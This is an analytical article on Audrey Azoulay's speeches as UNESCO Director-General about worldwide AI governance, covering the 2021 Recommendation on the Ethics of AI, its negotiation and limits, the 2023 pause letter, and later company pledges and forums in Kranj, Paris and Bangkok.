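# Audrey Azoulay's speeches on global AI governance and regulation

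## Azoulay's office and the UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics

Audrey Azoulay, a French civil servant and politician, was France's minister of culture from February 2016 to May 2017. She was Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, from 15 November 2017 to 15 November 2025, when Khaled El-Enany of Egypt succeeded her. In November 2021, two weeks after giving her a second term, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text on how governments should use and regulate AI. Azoulay later based her case for worldwide AI rules on the Recommendation.

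### What a Director-General can do

Governments founded UNESCO in 1945 to promote peace through cooperation in education, science and culture, and they still run it. Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every two years and sets policy. An Executive Board of 58 states prepares the agenda and oversees the work between meetings. The Director-General heads the staff. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the General Conference appoints the Director-General on the Board's recommendation. The Board chose Azoulay over Qatar's candidate by 30 votes to 28.

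The Director-General drafts UNESCO's programme and budget and takes part in its meetings, but has no vote in them. Azoulay could therefore propose a text on AI, choose the experts to draft it and convene the governments to negotiate it, but she could not adopt it or order a government or company to follow it. UNESCO itself has little more power over its members, since Article I of its constitution bars it from intervening in matters "essentially within their domestic jurisdiction".

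UNESCO's members set standards mainly through conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority. States do not ratify it and face no legal penalty for ignoring its contents. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which UNESCO's staff wrote for the drafters, says that recommendations are meant to influence national laws and practices. Regulators and courts can fine or stop a company for breaching a provision of the AI Recommendation only if a country has written that provision into its own law.

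After adoption, each member state must submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the session's close, in this case by 24 November 2022. Those authorities do not have to act on it.

### From study to adoption

UNESCO (2021), in its press release on the Recommendation's adoption, credited Azoulay with launching the project in 2018. The earliest documented step is a request in August of that year to COMEST, UNESCO's standing commission of independent experts on the ethics of science and technology, for a preliminary study of AI. In that study, dated 26 February 2019, COMEST stressed that no existing global instrument covered all the fields involved in developing and applying AI. A further study, dated 21 March 2019, examined the technical and legal question of whether states should want such an instrument. The Executive Board passed that question to the General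 Conference.

The General Conference responded at its 40th session in November 2019 with 40 C/Resolution 37. In it, the member states told the Director-General to prepare an international standard "in the form of a recommendation" and submit it in 2021. This ruled out a treaty before drafting began.

In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 experts from all of UNESCO's regions, chaired by Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem. Working online because of the pandemic, they produced a first version in about six weeks. UNESCO invited comments on it from June to August. According to UNESCO's preliminary report, which the blog post *UNESCO AI Ethics Report* (2020) reproduces at length, more than 600 people answered the online consultation and left more than 50,000 comments. About 500 more joined eleven regional meetings, and a similar number attended workshops. Some of those consulted wanted a bolder text that said outright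 that the world needs a stronger international legal framework for AI. Other UN bodies also pressed for firmer language on governance and human rights. The experts finished their revision on 7 September 2020, and governments then took over the text.

Forty-eight member states sent written comments. In 2021, 102 member states took part in an online negotiation from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. Delegates got through only a small part of the draft in April, so they met on twelve more days in June, for over 40 hours, and worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the official account of these talks, is unusually frank about who objected to what.

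Some of the hardest arguments were about human rights. Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights" from a paragraph under which states should also consider local customs and religious traditions. The other delegations kept the reference but made concessions elsewhere. Some states did not want UNESCO to create rights missing from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the negotiators stopped describing access to information and being told about algorithmic processing as rights, but kept privacy as one. Delegates also insisted that human rights law take priority over ethical principles, which would serve as guidance where technology moves faster than law.

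Russia proposed adding the words "on a voluntary basis" to the clause in which the General Conference recommends the text to states. Several delegations thought this went without saying, but they accepted it. Some of the Recommendation's more demanding wording survived because the text was not binding. When the talks turned to the role of business, delegates resisted weakening the language much further, arguing that the text was non-binding and that they had just called it voluntary. They had earlier used a similar argument to refuse Russia and Iran a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data.

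### The date, the number of states and the absence of the United States

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. The adopted text, published as *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives this date, but UNESCO's web page *Ethics of artificial intelligence* gives 24 November, perhaps because the session closed that day. Azoulay presented the Recommendation to journalists on 25 November.

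According to UNESCO's announcement at the time, 193 states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, without a counted vote. Later accounts often give 194 because the membership changed. UNESCO had 195 members when Azoulay took office. The United States and Israel left at the end of 2018, and the United States rejoined in 2023, raising the total from 193 to 194.

The United States had announced that departure in October 2017, while the Board was still choosing the new Director-General. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States left at the end of 2018. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again, and under the same rule its membership ends on 31 December 2026.

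The United States was therefore outside UNESCO when the member states ordered, negotiated and adopted the Recommendation. American officials attended the 2021 talks only as observers from a non-member state, like those from the Holy See. The US absence matters a good deal for a text with global ambitions, because many of the leading AI companies are American. It matters less in law, since neither joining UNESCO in 2023 nor leaving it changes the country's binding obligations on AI.

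### What the text contains

The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs. It is meant mainly for states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, but it also offers guidance to companies, researchers and anyone else involved in an AI system between its design and its disposal. It does not give a single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would become outdated. Instead, it covers systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", including by learning, reasoning, prediction or planning.

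| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Four values | Human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Ten principles | Proportionality and "do no harm"; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; governance open to many stakeholders |
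| Eleven policy areas | Ethical impact assessment; governance; data; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

The values and principles overlap heavily with earlier AI guidelines, as the expert group acknowledged. The group regarded proportionality as new, and it made the environment a value because other documents had neglected it. The policy areas are more distinctive and quite specific. Under the Recommendation, states should set aside public money for programmes that bring women and girls into the digital economy. Users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system imitating one, and to ask for a human instead. A company from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow those standards when it exports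 to a country that has none.

The Recommendation's main practical tool is the ethical impact assessment, a review of an AI system's likely effects on people and their rights, workers and the environment that also sets out steps to prevent harm. Under paragraphs 50 to 53, states should introduce frameworks for these assessments and adopt regulation that sets out a procedure, particularly for public authorities. Developers should broadly test systems that may put human rights at risk before putting them on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. The process should include outside review, and the public should be able to see the assessments "where appropriate", a qualification that gives ministries and companies wide discretion to keep them private.

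Russia's delegates objected to this part of the draft. They argued that it was not UNESCO's role to evaluate states, and that both the impact assessment and the readiness assessment, a companion review of how well prepared a country is, should be available only on request. Many delegations disagreed, but they pointed out that the paragraph already referred to "interested Member States". Governments can therefore decline the methods UNESCO offers.

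Paragraph 35 of the Recommendation, on human oversight, calls on states to ensure that it is always possible to trace ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand over control in limited contexts for efficacy, but the decision and the accountability for it stay with them. "As a rule", they should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Another paragraph advises states against giving AI systems legal personality, so that a company could not blame its software. Japan asked the rapporteur to record that it wanted to leave the question of legal personality open.

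The Recommendation's best-known provision is the last sentence of paragraph 26, under proportionality, which says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring generally means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics in ways that affect how they are treated. The provision is broad on its face, with no exception for national security or policing. But the Recommendation defines neither practice, so a government can call its own programme something else. "Should not" is also weaker than the "must not" used earlier in the paragraph, where the Recommendation restates duties that states already have by saying that the use of an AI method must not violate human rights.

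Some of the 193 states that agreed to this sentence were already doing what it condemns. The news agency IPS, in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), noted that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents. UNESCO officials did not name any countries but admitted to "difficult conversations" along the way. When journalists asked what a non-binding text could achieve, the officials replied that member states knew the world needed the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction.

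### The duty to report

The Recommendation does not require states to report on how they apply it, although descriptions of it often mention such a duty. Its monitoring chapter says that states should "credibly and transparently" evaluate their own AI policies, according to their specific conditions, and that they "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an observatory. UNESCO's role is to supply methods and to collect and share what countries have learned.

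The obligation to report comes from UNESCO membership. The organization's rules require member states to report to the General Conference on what they have done about the recommendations it adopts, and under UNESCO's constitution the General Conference receives and considers those reports. In 2020, UNESCO's staff told the AI experts to expect a report from each state roughly every four years, though they wrote that states would be "invited" to send one. UNESCO (2024), an evaluation of reporting in the culture sector, used stronger language, describing reports on three of that sector's recommendations as required of all member states, even though the recommendations are not legally binding.

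A government that adopted the Recommendation must therefore report to UNESCO on what it has done, though it may report that it has done nothing. The sanctions are weak even for failing to report. A member state can lose its vote in the General Conference if it falls too far behind on its contributions, but the constitution's voting rules do not take away its vote for not submitting a report.

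## Her case for worldwide rules based on human rights

Azoulay began to argue for common AI principles in 2018, more than a year before UNESCO's member states told her to draft the Recommendation. She gave her reasons most fully that year in an interview in The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an issue of UNESCO's own magazine, and in an article for the December issue of the *UN Chronicle*, a United Nations magazine (2018). In later speeches and statements she repeated parts of this case but asked steadily more of governments.

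### The argument in five steps

Azoulay never laid the argument out formally, but her words support this version:

1. AI affects human rights. In the *UN Chronicle* she asked how to keep algorithms from infringing rights "from privacy and data confidentiality to freedom of choice and freedom of conscience".
2. Law moves more slowly than research. She told the *Courier* that AI research was advancing "at a very rapid pace", while the legal, social and ethical environments needed to guide it were "evolving very slowly".
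3. The problem crosses borders, so separate codes will not solve it. Reflection had to be global, she wrote, "so as to avoid a 'pick-and-choose' approach to ethics".
4. UNESCO is the place to agree on common rules. She called it "a universal forum where everyone's voice is heard and respected".
5. States should therefore agree on common principles at UNESCO and write them into national law. In 2018 she proposed only "a common global foundation of ethical principles". She added the demand for national regulation after the Recommendation's adoption.

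Azoulay's claim about rights is the least controversial part of her case. She described two ways AI could do harm. She told The UNESCO Courier that algorithms trained on ordinary human language had picked up prejudices from the text, so machines might treat people in discriminatory or racist ways. In the *UN Chronicle* she also asked whether people can act freely when software anticipates and guides their desires, which is presumably why she listed freedom of conscience beside the more familiar worry about privacy. But in both pieces she also described AI as a great opportunity for the UN's development goals.

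States already have duties to protect privacy and prevent discrimination, so harm to rights does not by itself justify new rules. Azoulay's case therefore depends heavily on the slowness of law, which also counts against her own remedy. Speakers at a UNESCO conference in Paris in March 2019 complained that international standards had historically followed new technology instead of anticipating it, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*. UNESCO then took more than two and a half years to adopt the Recommendation, and national laws based on it would take longer still. The member states answered that ethical principles could guide lawmakers in the meantime.

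Azoulay did not explain what she meant by "pick-and-choose" ethics. The context suggests she was worried about the growing number of initiatives from companies, science academies, governments and international organisations, which she thought needed "more robust coordination". When there are many codes, a company can sign the one that restricts it least. But a voluntary text gives governments much the same freedom, since each can apply the paragraphs it likes. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, an official in the UN Secretary-General's office, told the Paris conference that "we cannot rely on everyone to be good", warning about the growing preference for non-binding agreements.

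Azoulay argued for UNESCO as the forum by citing its experience. She told the *Courier* that it had spent over twenty years developing international instruments on bioethics and the ethics of science. The magazine listed five, none of them a treaty, from a 1997 declaration on the human genome to a 2017 recommendation on scientific researchers. The list is good evidence that UNESCO can get governments to agree on ethical texts, but weak evidence that the texts then change national law. UNESCO was also not the only candidate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had set up its own expert group on AI principles in 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019). Ángel Gurría, then head of the OECD, also spoke at the Paris conference.

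### From a possible debate to national regulation

In 2018 Azoulay was careful about what governments might agree to. She told the *Courier* that UNESCO should lead a universal debate that would make common principles possible, "if Member States so wish". In the *UN Chronicle* she wrote that the dialogue "could eventually lead" to key ethical principles, again with the states' agreement. She also wrote there that the world should "regulate" AI so that it conforms to fundamental rights, but she did not say who should do this or with what kind of law. The *Courier*'s editors went further in their introduction, calling an international regulatory instrument "essential".

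By 4 March 2019, when she opened the Paris conference, Azoulay had dropped the word "eventually". ITEdgeNews quoted her as saying that the time was "more than ripe to define the ethical principles" that should frame the technology. She announced COMEST's preliminary study of AI, then six days old, as support for governments' own thinking. According to Digital Watch, she also argued that data represents choices people have made, and she wanted a worldwide discussion of those choices, not only among technical scientists, before they affected society.

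Two years later, in *Video address by Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General of UNESCO*, Azoulay (2021) marked the opening of an AI research centre in Slovenia by announcing that the draft Recommendation had "now been finalized". This was premature, since governments had yet to negotiate the text. She said that if the General Conference adopted the Recommendation, it would be the first global standard-setting instrument on the ethics of AI.

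After the Recommendation was adopted, Azoulay urged states to apply it. "The world needs rules for artificial intelligence to benefit humanity," she said in a statement quoted by UN News (2021). She called the Recommendation "a major answer" that gave states the responsibility to apply it "at their level", and promised that UNESCO would support them and ask for regular reports. In March 2023 she told governments that it was "high time to implement the strategies and regulations at national level". That September she extended the demand to schools, saying in UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* that generative AI, which produces text and images, could not enter education without public engagement and safeguards. Very few countries had such policies at the time.

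Much of this change reflects the limits of her office. She had no mandate to prepare an instrument until November 2019, and no agreed text to cite until November 2021. A demand for national regulation in 2018 would have gone beyond what the member states had authorised. Even in 2023, she did not ask in these statements for a treaty or for penalties against states that ignored the Recommendation.

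### The pause letter and the statement of 30 March 2023

Azoulay's case met a harder test in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank on AI, issued *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and signed by researchers and technology executives. It asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. A few early ones were false, and the institute's staff admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had maliciously added names to the list.

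The signatories described a race to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". They wanted developers to build a powerful system only once they had good reason to be confident that its risks were manageable. They did not want to halt AI development in general.

Eight days later UNESCO called on governments to implement the Recommendation immediately. Azoulay said AI needed stronger ethical rules and called this "the challenge of our time". According to Ghana News Agency's *UNESCO calls for stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence*, a report from the German agency dpa, she presented the call as a reaction to the demand for a moratorium. The press reports do not quote her supporting or opposing the pause.

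This call came with the claim that the Recommendation provides "all the necessary safeguards", and press reports disagreed about whose words these were. China Daily quoted them as Azoulay's. Musto (2023), in *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI*, a report for Fox News, attributed them to UNESCO's press release. Musto also quoted Azoulay at greater length, and in that version she calls the Recommendation "the appropriate normative framework" and goes straight on to its adoption in 2021. Musto's version is probably right, because a reporter shortening a press release could easily run two sentences together, so the phrase is more likely UNESCO's than Azoulay's. She shares responsibility for the claim because she headed the organisation and her own statement went out with it, but it is not safe to quote it as hers.

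Whoever wrote it, the claim can be checked against the paragraphs of UNESCO's Recommendation:

| What the signatories asked for | What the Recommendation contains |
|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, or a government moratorium if no pause comes quickly | Nothing |
| Shared safety protocols, under independent audit, that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | International standards with measurable, testable levels of safety (paragraph 64) and outside review (53), but no minimum level |
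| New regulators dedicated to AI | Oversight of sensitive uses by "appropriate" authorities, such as data protection bodies (62) |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Monitoring of AI systems in all phases (52), but nothing on computing power |
| Watermarks to tell synthetic content from real, and ways to track leaked models | A duty to tell users when a service relies on AI (38), but nothing on watermarks or leaks |
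| Auditing and certification | Audit (43), and certification as an option for states to consider (56) |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | Liability frameworks "where necessary" (68) |
| Public funding for technical safety research | Continuous support from states and companies for research on safety and security risks (64) |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Retraining, social protection and possible tax changes for workers (118), and media literacy against disinformation (114) |

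Governments had already agreed in 2021 to much of what the signatories wanted on auditing, liability, safety research and help for displaced workers. But the Recommendation contains no pause and no tracking of computing power, which limits how large a system a company can train. The closest provision to a stopping rule is paragraph 57, under which public authorities should assess AI systems and prohibit the use of any that would breach the state's human rights obligations. Because it covers only the use of AI, it would not stop a company from training a larger model.

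The timing also differs. The Recommendation covers AI from research and design onwards, but its specific demand for broad testing applies before a system goes on the market. The signatories were worried about an earlier point, when a company begins to train a system whose abilities it cannot predict. The testing demand would never apply to a company that trained a dangerous system and kept it for its own use.

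The Recommendation therefore lacked some of the safeguards needed against the dangers in the letter. UNESCO's staff seem to have had other dangers in mind. Their reported statement listed discrimination, stereotyping, disinformation, privacy, data protection, and human and environmental rights. The Recommendation covers these subjects at length, while the letter has only a line on propaganda. The claim that the Recommendation contains all the necessary safeguards is much closer to the truth for these harms, but it is still too strong because the Recommendation is not binding. In March 2023, according to Musto, more than 40 of the 193 countries that had adopted the text were working with UNESCO on national rules.

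The laboratories did not pause. About a year later, the Future of Life Institute wrote that regulators had made progress but that "the technology has advanced faster", which was also Azoulay's complaint in 2018.

### Disagreement about human rights

One objection to an argument based on human rights is that governments disagree about what those rights require. In 2018 Azoulay wrote of the fundamental rights "that frame our democratic horizon", although many UNESCO members are not democracies. Paragraph 65 of the Recommendation is a compromise on this point. It asks governments to respect the precedence of human rights while fully considering local customs and religion. Iran and Russia had tried to delete that precedence from the paragraph. Governments that filter what their citizens read online and governments that consider such filtering censorship can both claim to follow the compromise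 wording.

UNESCO replies that it did not have to settle the content of these rights. Its flyer on the Recommendation describes them as "existing human rights anchored in binding international laws". On this view, governments had already agreed on the basics in treaties and only had to work out what those rights mean for AI. Paragraph 11 of the Recommendation also requires any limit on a right to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

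This reply works only where a state has accepted the treaty in question. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and freedom of conscience, two of the rights Azoulay named. States that have ratified it still disagree about which limits on rights are proportionate, and UNESCO has no court to decide between them. Azoulay's argument can still be sound if the Recommendation is a standard that critics can hold a government to, but not if the argument depends on governments applying the same rules in the same way.

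### Machine autonomy and extreme risks

In 2018, Azoulay told the *Courier* that machines were "gaining a little more autonomy each day" and had begun to call human identity into question, but she did not present this autonomy as a danger to human survival. She said there were no answers yet to the questions of how far people should let a machine's autonomy and decision-making power go, who is responsible for an accident, and who decides which values a machine acquires in training.

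In the *UN Chronicle* a few months later, she wrote that the guiding principle of AI is "not to become autonomous or replace human intelligence". This makes more sense as a view of what AI should be for than as a description of the technology. As a description, it is hard to reconcile with her earlier remark, and it conflicts with the Recommendation, in which member states described AI systems as designed to operate "with varying degrees of autonomy".

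In the same issue of the *Courier*, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote that machines pose "no existential threat to humanity", and the magazine's glossary called artificial general intelligence, a conscious machine able to solve any kind of problem, "pure fiction, for now". Azoulay made neither claim. She asked about responsibility, values and identity, but not about what would happen if people could no longer stop a machine.

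The Recommendation has a similar emphasis. Under paragraph 26, people should make the final decision when its effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse. Under paragraph 55, states should investigate and prevent malicious uses. Its only passage on the long term is about human self-understanding, agency and dignity. It has no provision on systems that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

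The general provisions are arguably broad enough to cover a catastrophe. Paragraph 25 calls for risk assessment and preventive measures wherever any harm to people might occur, and the member states meant the text to cover "known and unknown impacts". Azoulay's argument also covers one, since a catastrophe would violate the right to life. But a rule giving people the final decision helps only if they can enforce it, and the signatories of the pause letter doubted that they could. Resolving that doubt takes technical work on how systems behave, so Azoulay was at least partly wrong on this point when she told the Paris conference that the issues AI raises "are not technological".

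Extreme risks also weaken the case for making worldwide AI rules through UNESCO. The Recommendation covers ethical issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", which centres on education, science, culture and communication. Governments that wanted to control weapons or large data centres would need another body.

UNESCO had already heard from some of the letter's signatories. Bengio had given an interview on a different subject for the same 2018 issue of the *Courier*, and Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe had spoken at the 2019 Paris conference. In June 2023 UNESCO published a policy paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its claim was more modest than the one in March and easier to defend. According to ArtDependence's *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper discussed how the Recommendation "can help identify and clarify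 key ethical concerns" and suggested a procedure for dealing with risks during an AI project.

### A forum without the leading AI power

When Azoulay called for immediate implementation of UNESCO's Recommendation in March 2023, the United States, whose government was best placed to make OpenAI pause, was not a member of UNESCO. It had not adopted the Recommendation and did not have to report to UNESCO on it. The letter's signatories cited the AI principles of the OECD, to which the United States belongs, as a precedent for their safety requirement, and did not mention the Recommendation.

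Azoulay seems to have used "universal" to mean that every country should be heard, including those that build no powerful systems. In 2018 she wanted Africa to take part "upstream", contributing to AI's development as well as benefiting from it. That December, UNESCO opened its series of regional debates with one in Marrakech on AI and Africa. A small country without an AI industry has the same vote as China in UNESCO's General Conference, while most such countries have no vote in the OECD.

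Countries can also regulate what American companies sell to them. A health ministry can demand an impact assessment before it buys a diagnostic system, whatever the United States has signed. This works for products on the market but not for training, which can take place entirely inside the developer's own country before there is anything to import. To cover training, Azoulay's plan needed the United States, which rejoined UNESCO a few months after her statement but is now leaving again.

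## What she asked of governments and companies in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Azoulay began asking companies, as well as governments, to apply UNESCO's Recommendation. She did so at the Global Forum, UNESCO's recurring conference on the ethics of AI, in Kranj, Slovenia. A year later UNESCO brought ministers together during the AI Action Summit in Paris, and in June 2025 she opened the next Global Forum in Bangkok.

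### Kranj and the eight signatories

More than 600 people from nearly seventy countries attended the Kranj forum, according to the Slovenian government's account, *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* (GOV.SI, 2024). Azoulay told them the world urgently needed to cooperate if people were to take an active part in events instead of watching them. Le Priol (2024), covering the forum for the French newspaper La Croix, reported her saying it was not up to governments alone to act.

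On 5 February 2024 eight organisations signed a commitment to apply the Recommendation: Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, the Spanish telecoms operator Telefónica, the food technology company INNIT, and GSMA, which lobbies for mobile network operators. OpenAI and Google did not sign. According to UN News' *World News in Brief*, Azoulay said the signatories had made "the same concrete commitment" as states, and she asked all technology companies to follow.

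UNESCO said in its press release, *AI Ethics*, that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their full role in guaranteeing human rights. That is too strong, because, as Le Priol pointed out, the Recommendation binds neither the companies nor the states that adopted it.

The letter itself is two pages long. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics*, a detailed summary by a Nigerian press freedom group, shows that the signatories accepted these points:

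- Companies must carry out due diligence to find the harmful effects of their AI systems, and must prevent, reduce or remedy those effects in time, "in line with domestic legislation".
- They must test a system before releasing it.
- They must keep assessing its risks after release, because updates and further training can change how it behaves.
- They are responsible for making sure that their products meet safety standards and comply with UNESCO's principles.

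The signatories called this "an ethical minimum which must be upheld". But they specifically committed only to collaborate with UNESCO, and Media Rights Agenda mentions no deadline, duty to report, outside monitor or penalty. The reference to domestic legislation is also least helpful to a company in countries that have no AI law, where people most need protection.

Two of the signatories, Microsoft and Telefónica, were co-chairs of UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI. The council's tasks included designing and carrying out the Recommendation's ethical impact assessment and contributing to regional regulations. Companies can help with this work because they know their own systems far better than UNESCO's staff do. But they are also helping to write the test for their own products, which makes an independent check more important.

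### Whether anyone has checked

In Kranj, Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, told Le Priol that voluntary initiatives can collapse when they conflict with financial interests. He cited the social network X, which had left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation the year before. Marsh thought UNESCO's initiative might prove more solid but said it was too early to know.

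Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, answered that civil society had to hold the signatories to account. He said ordinary people could do this by choosing what they buy, campaigning and putting pressure on their governments. But at the Bangkok forum in 2025, Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said many civil society groups had lost funding since President Trump shut down the US Agency for International Development.

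Information on how companies govern AI has improved, but not for the eight signatories as a group. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies and examines patterns across regions and industries, but does not audit the Kranj commitment. Telefónica appears in several of its case studies of good practice, which are not audits either. It is therefore still unclear, two years after the eight companies made the commitment, whether they kept it.

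Only 13 per cent of companies overall said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework. About 12 per cent reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems, and 72 per cent reported no AI impact assessment of any kind. Fewer than one in ten reported assessing the effects on human rights. Human oversight and impact assessment are both central to the Recommendation.

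These figures measure what companies disclose, so a company that assesses its systems but doesn't report it would look the same as one that doesn't assess them. The researchers used a language model to search annual reports, policies and websites, checked at least a tenth of the sample by hand, and invited companies to correct the results.

Of the companies that named a framework, 53 per cent cited the EU's AI Act, although nearly half of those operate outside the EU. The next most cited were a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, at 12 per cent, and the international ISO/IEC standards, at 10 per cent. The Recommendation was also an option, so at most 10 per cent can have cited it, or roughly 40 of the 2,972 companies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO concluded that companies are much more likely to adhere to a framework when the law requires it, and their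 findings are some of the best evidence for Marsh's objection.

### The Paris summit

Azoulay dedicated the International Day of Education, on 24 January 2025, to AI and, in her first request of the year, asked member states to invest in training teachers and students to use it responsibly (The Financial Express, *UNESCO dedicates the International Day of Education 2025 to Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Her message for the day, *Mensaje de la Sra. Audrey Azoulay, Directora General de la UNESCO* (2025), described AI as the seed of an anthropological revolution that challenges how people understand their own intelligence.

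France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. *Unesco AI ACTION SUMMIT* (2025), a notice from Orbicom, a network of UNESCO university chairs, listed an official UNESCO side event for the second day. UNESCO also held a ministerial session called "Preparing AI for the World, Preparing the World for AI". According to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025), the ministers came from Cambodia, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Thailand.

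They discussed how their countries were preparing for AI. Renato Solidum, the Philippine science secretary, said that two programmes had trained more than 49,000 people in data science and AI, and that his government was giving agencies, local industries and researchers access to AI infrastructure. Most of this was about gaining the benefits of AI rather than restraining the companies that build it.

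A reliable text or video of Azoulay's remarks in Paris is hard to find, and the Philippine account does not mention her. The session's title resembles a slogan she used in Bangkok four months later, but that does not show what she said in February.

The summit's closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, mentions the Recommendation once, in a list of existing initiatives that the signatories acknowledge. The list also includes UN resolutions, the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. A later paragraph names the Bangkok forum as one of the next milestones. The signatories did not promise to apply the Recommendation or to report on it.

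Fifty-eight states, including China and the Vatican, signed the text, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, even though the text was mild. Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritius, Peru, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, five of the eleven countries at UNESCO's session, are also missing from the Canadian list. Their ministers had just taken part in a discussion of AI governance, so a country's absence from the list is weak evidence that it rejected the Recommendation. The American and British absences matter more because of the AI developers based in those countries.

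### Bangkok

The third Global Forum, from 24 to 27 June 2025, was about twice the size of the one in Kranj, with more than 1,200 participants from 88 countries. Azoulay opened it on 25 June with Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra. According to ASPBAE, an Asia-Pacific adult education association that attended, both stressed the need to turn the Recommendation into concrete national policies.

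Azoulay's speech is easy to find only in press reports, which word the same remarks differently, so their quotations are a safer guide to her meaning than to her exact words. The Nation's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025) reported that she saw great promise in AI for farming and for health care in remote areas, but warned that it could widen the gap between those who benefit and those left behind. She said UNESCO's task was to prepare the world for AI and AI for the world. As evidence of progress, she said that more than 70 countries were using UNESCO's readiness assessment and that UNESCO had trained over 8,000 judges and legal professionals.

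Her main announcement was a global network of AI supervisory authorities, the public bodies that oversee how organisations use AI. The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics* describes it as a way to make rules more consistent across borders and better protect citizens. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* describes a more modest purpose, to build capacity and share knowledge, and reports that UNESCO launched a second network for civil society and universities.

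The supervisory network already had members before the speech. According to CNPD (2025), Luxembourg's data protection authority, an official from its AI department attended a closed session on 24 June at which members discussed priorities and heard about the benefits of joining. The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure had helped UNESCO develop the network. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the network has any power over companies. But its members may have such powers at home, which makes the network more promising than a public pledge. A regulator that learns from another how to inspect an AI system can use that knowledge to enforce its own country's law.

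The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025), a South China Morning Post report from a trip that UNESCO paid for, noted that OpenAI, Google, China's DeepSeek and government delegations from the United States and China were absent from the Bangkok forum. An American diplomat, Seth Center, had spoken in Kranj the year before. Most of the 35 ministers in Bangkok came from the Asia-Pacific region, Africa and Latin America.

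Irakli Khodeli, who heads ethics in UNESCO's AI unit, told The Star that the forum was a workshop where members compared notes, "not a talk shop". Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said on a panel that countries easily agree on a word such as transparency, but that turning it into measures is much harder.

### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO offers the Readiness Assessment Methodology, its review of how prepared a country is, as its answer to that difficulty. In outline, a government goes through these steps:

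1. It agrees to take part and gives the work to a team. Jamaica's working body included three people under 30, as an official from the prime minister's office said in Kranj.
2. It answers a questionnaire on its laws, strategies, institutions and activities in AI. One question is whether it has specifically considered "the impact of AI on land and water use".
3. It uses the answers to find gaps and inconsistencies, for example in how it protects human rights, the environment or groups at risk of exclusion.
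4. It writes or revises its national AI policy to fill those gaps.
5. UNESCO collects the country reports in an online observatory, which it was setting up with the Alan Turing Institute in London and the International Telecommunication Union, so that other governments can learn from them.

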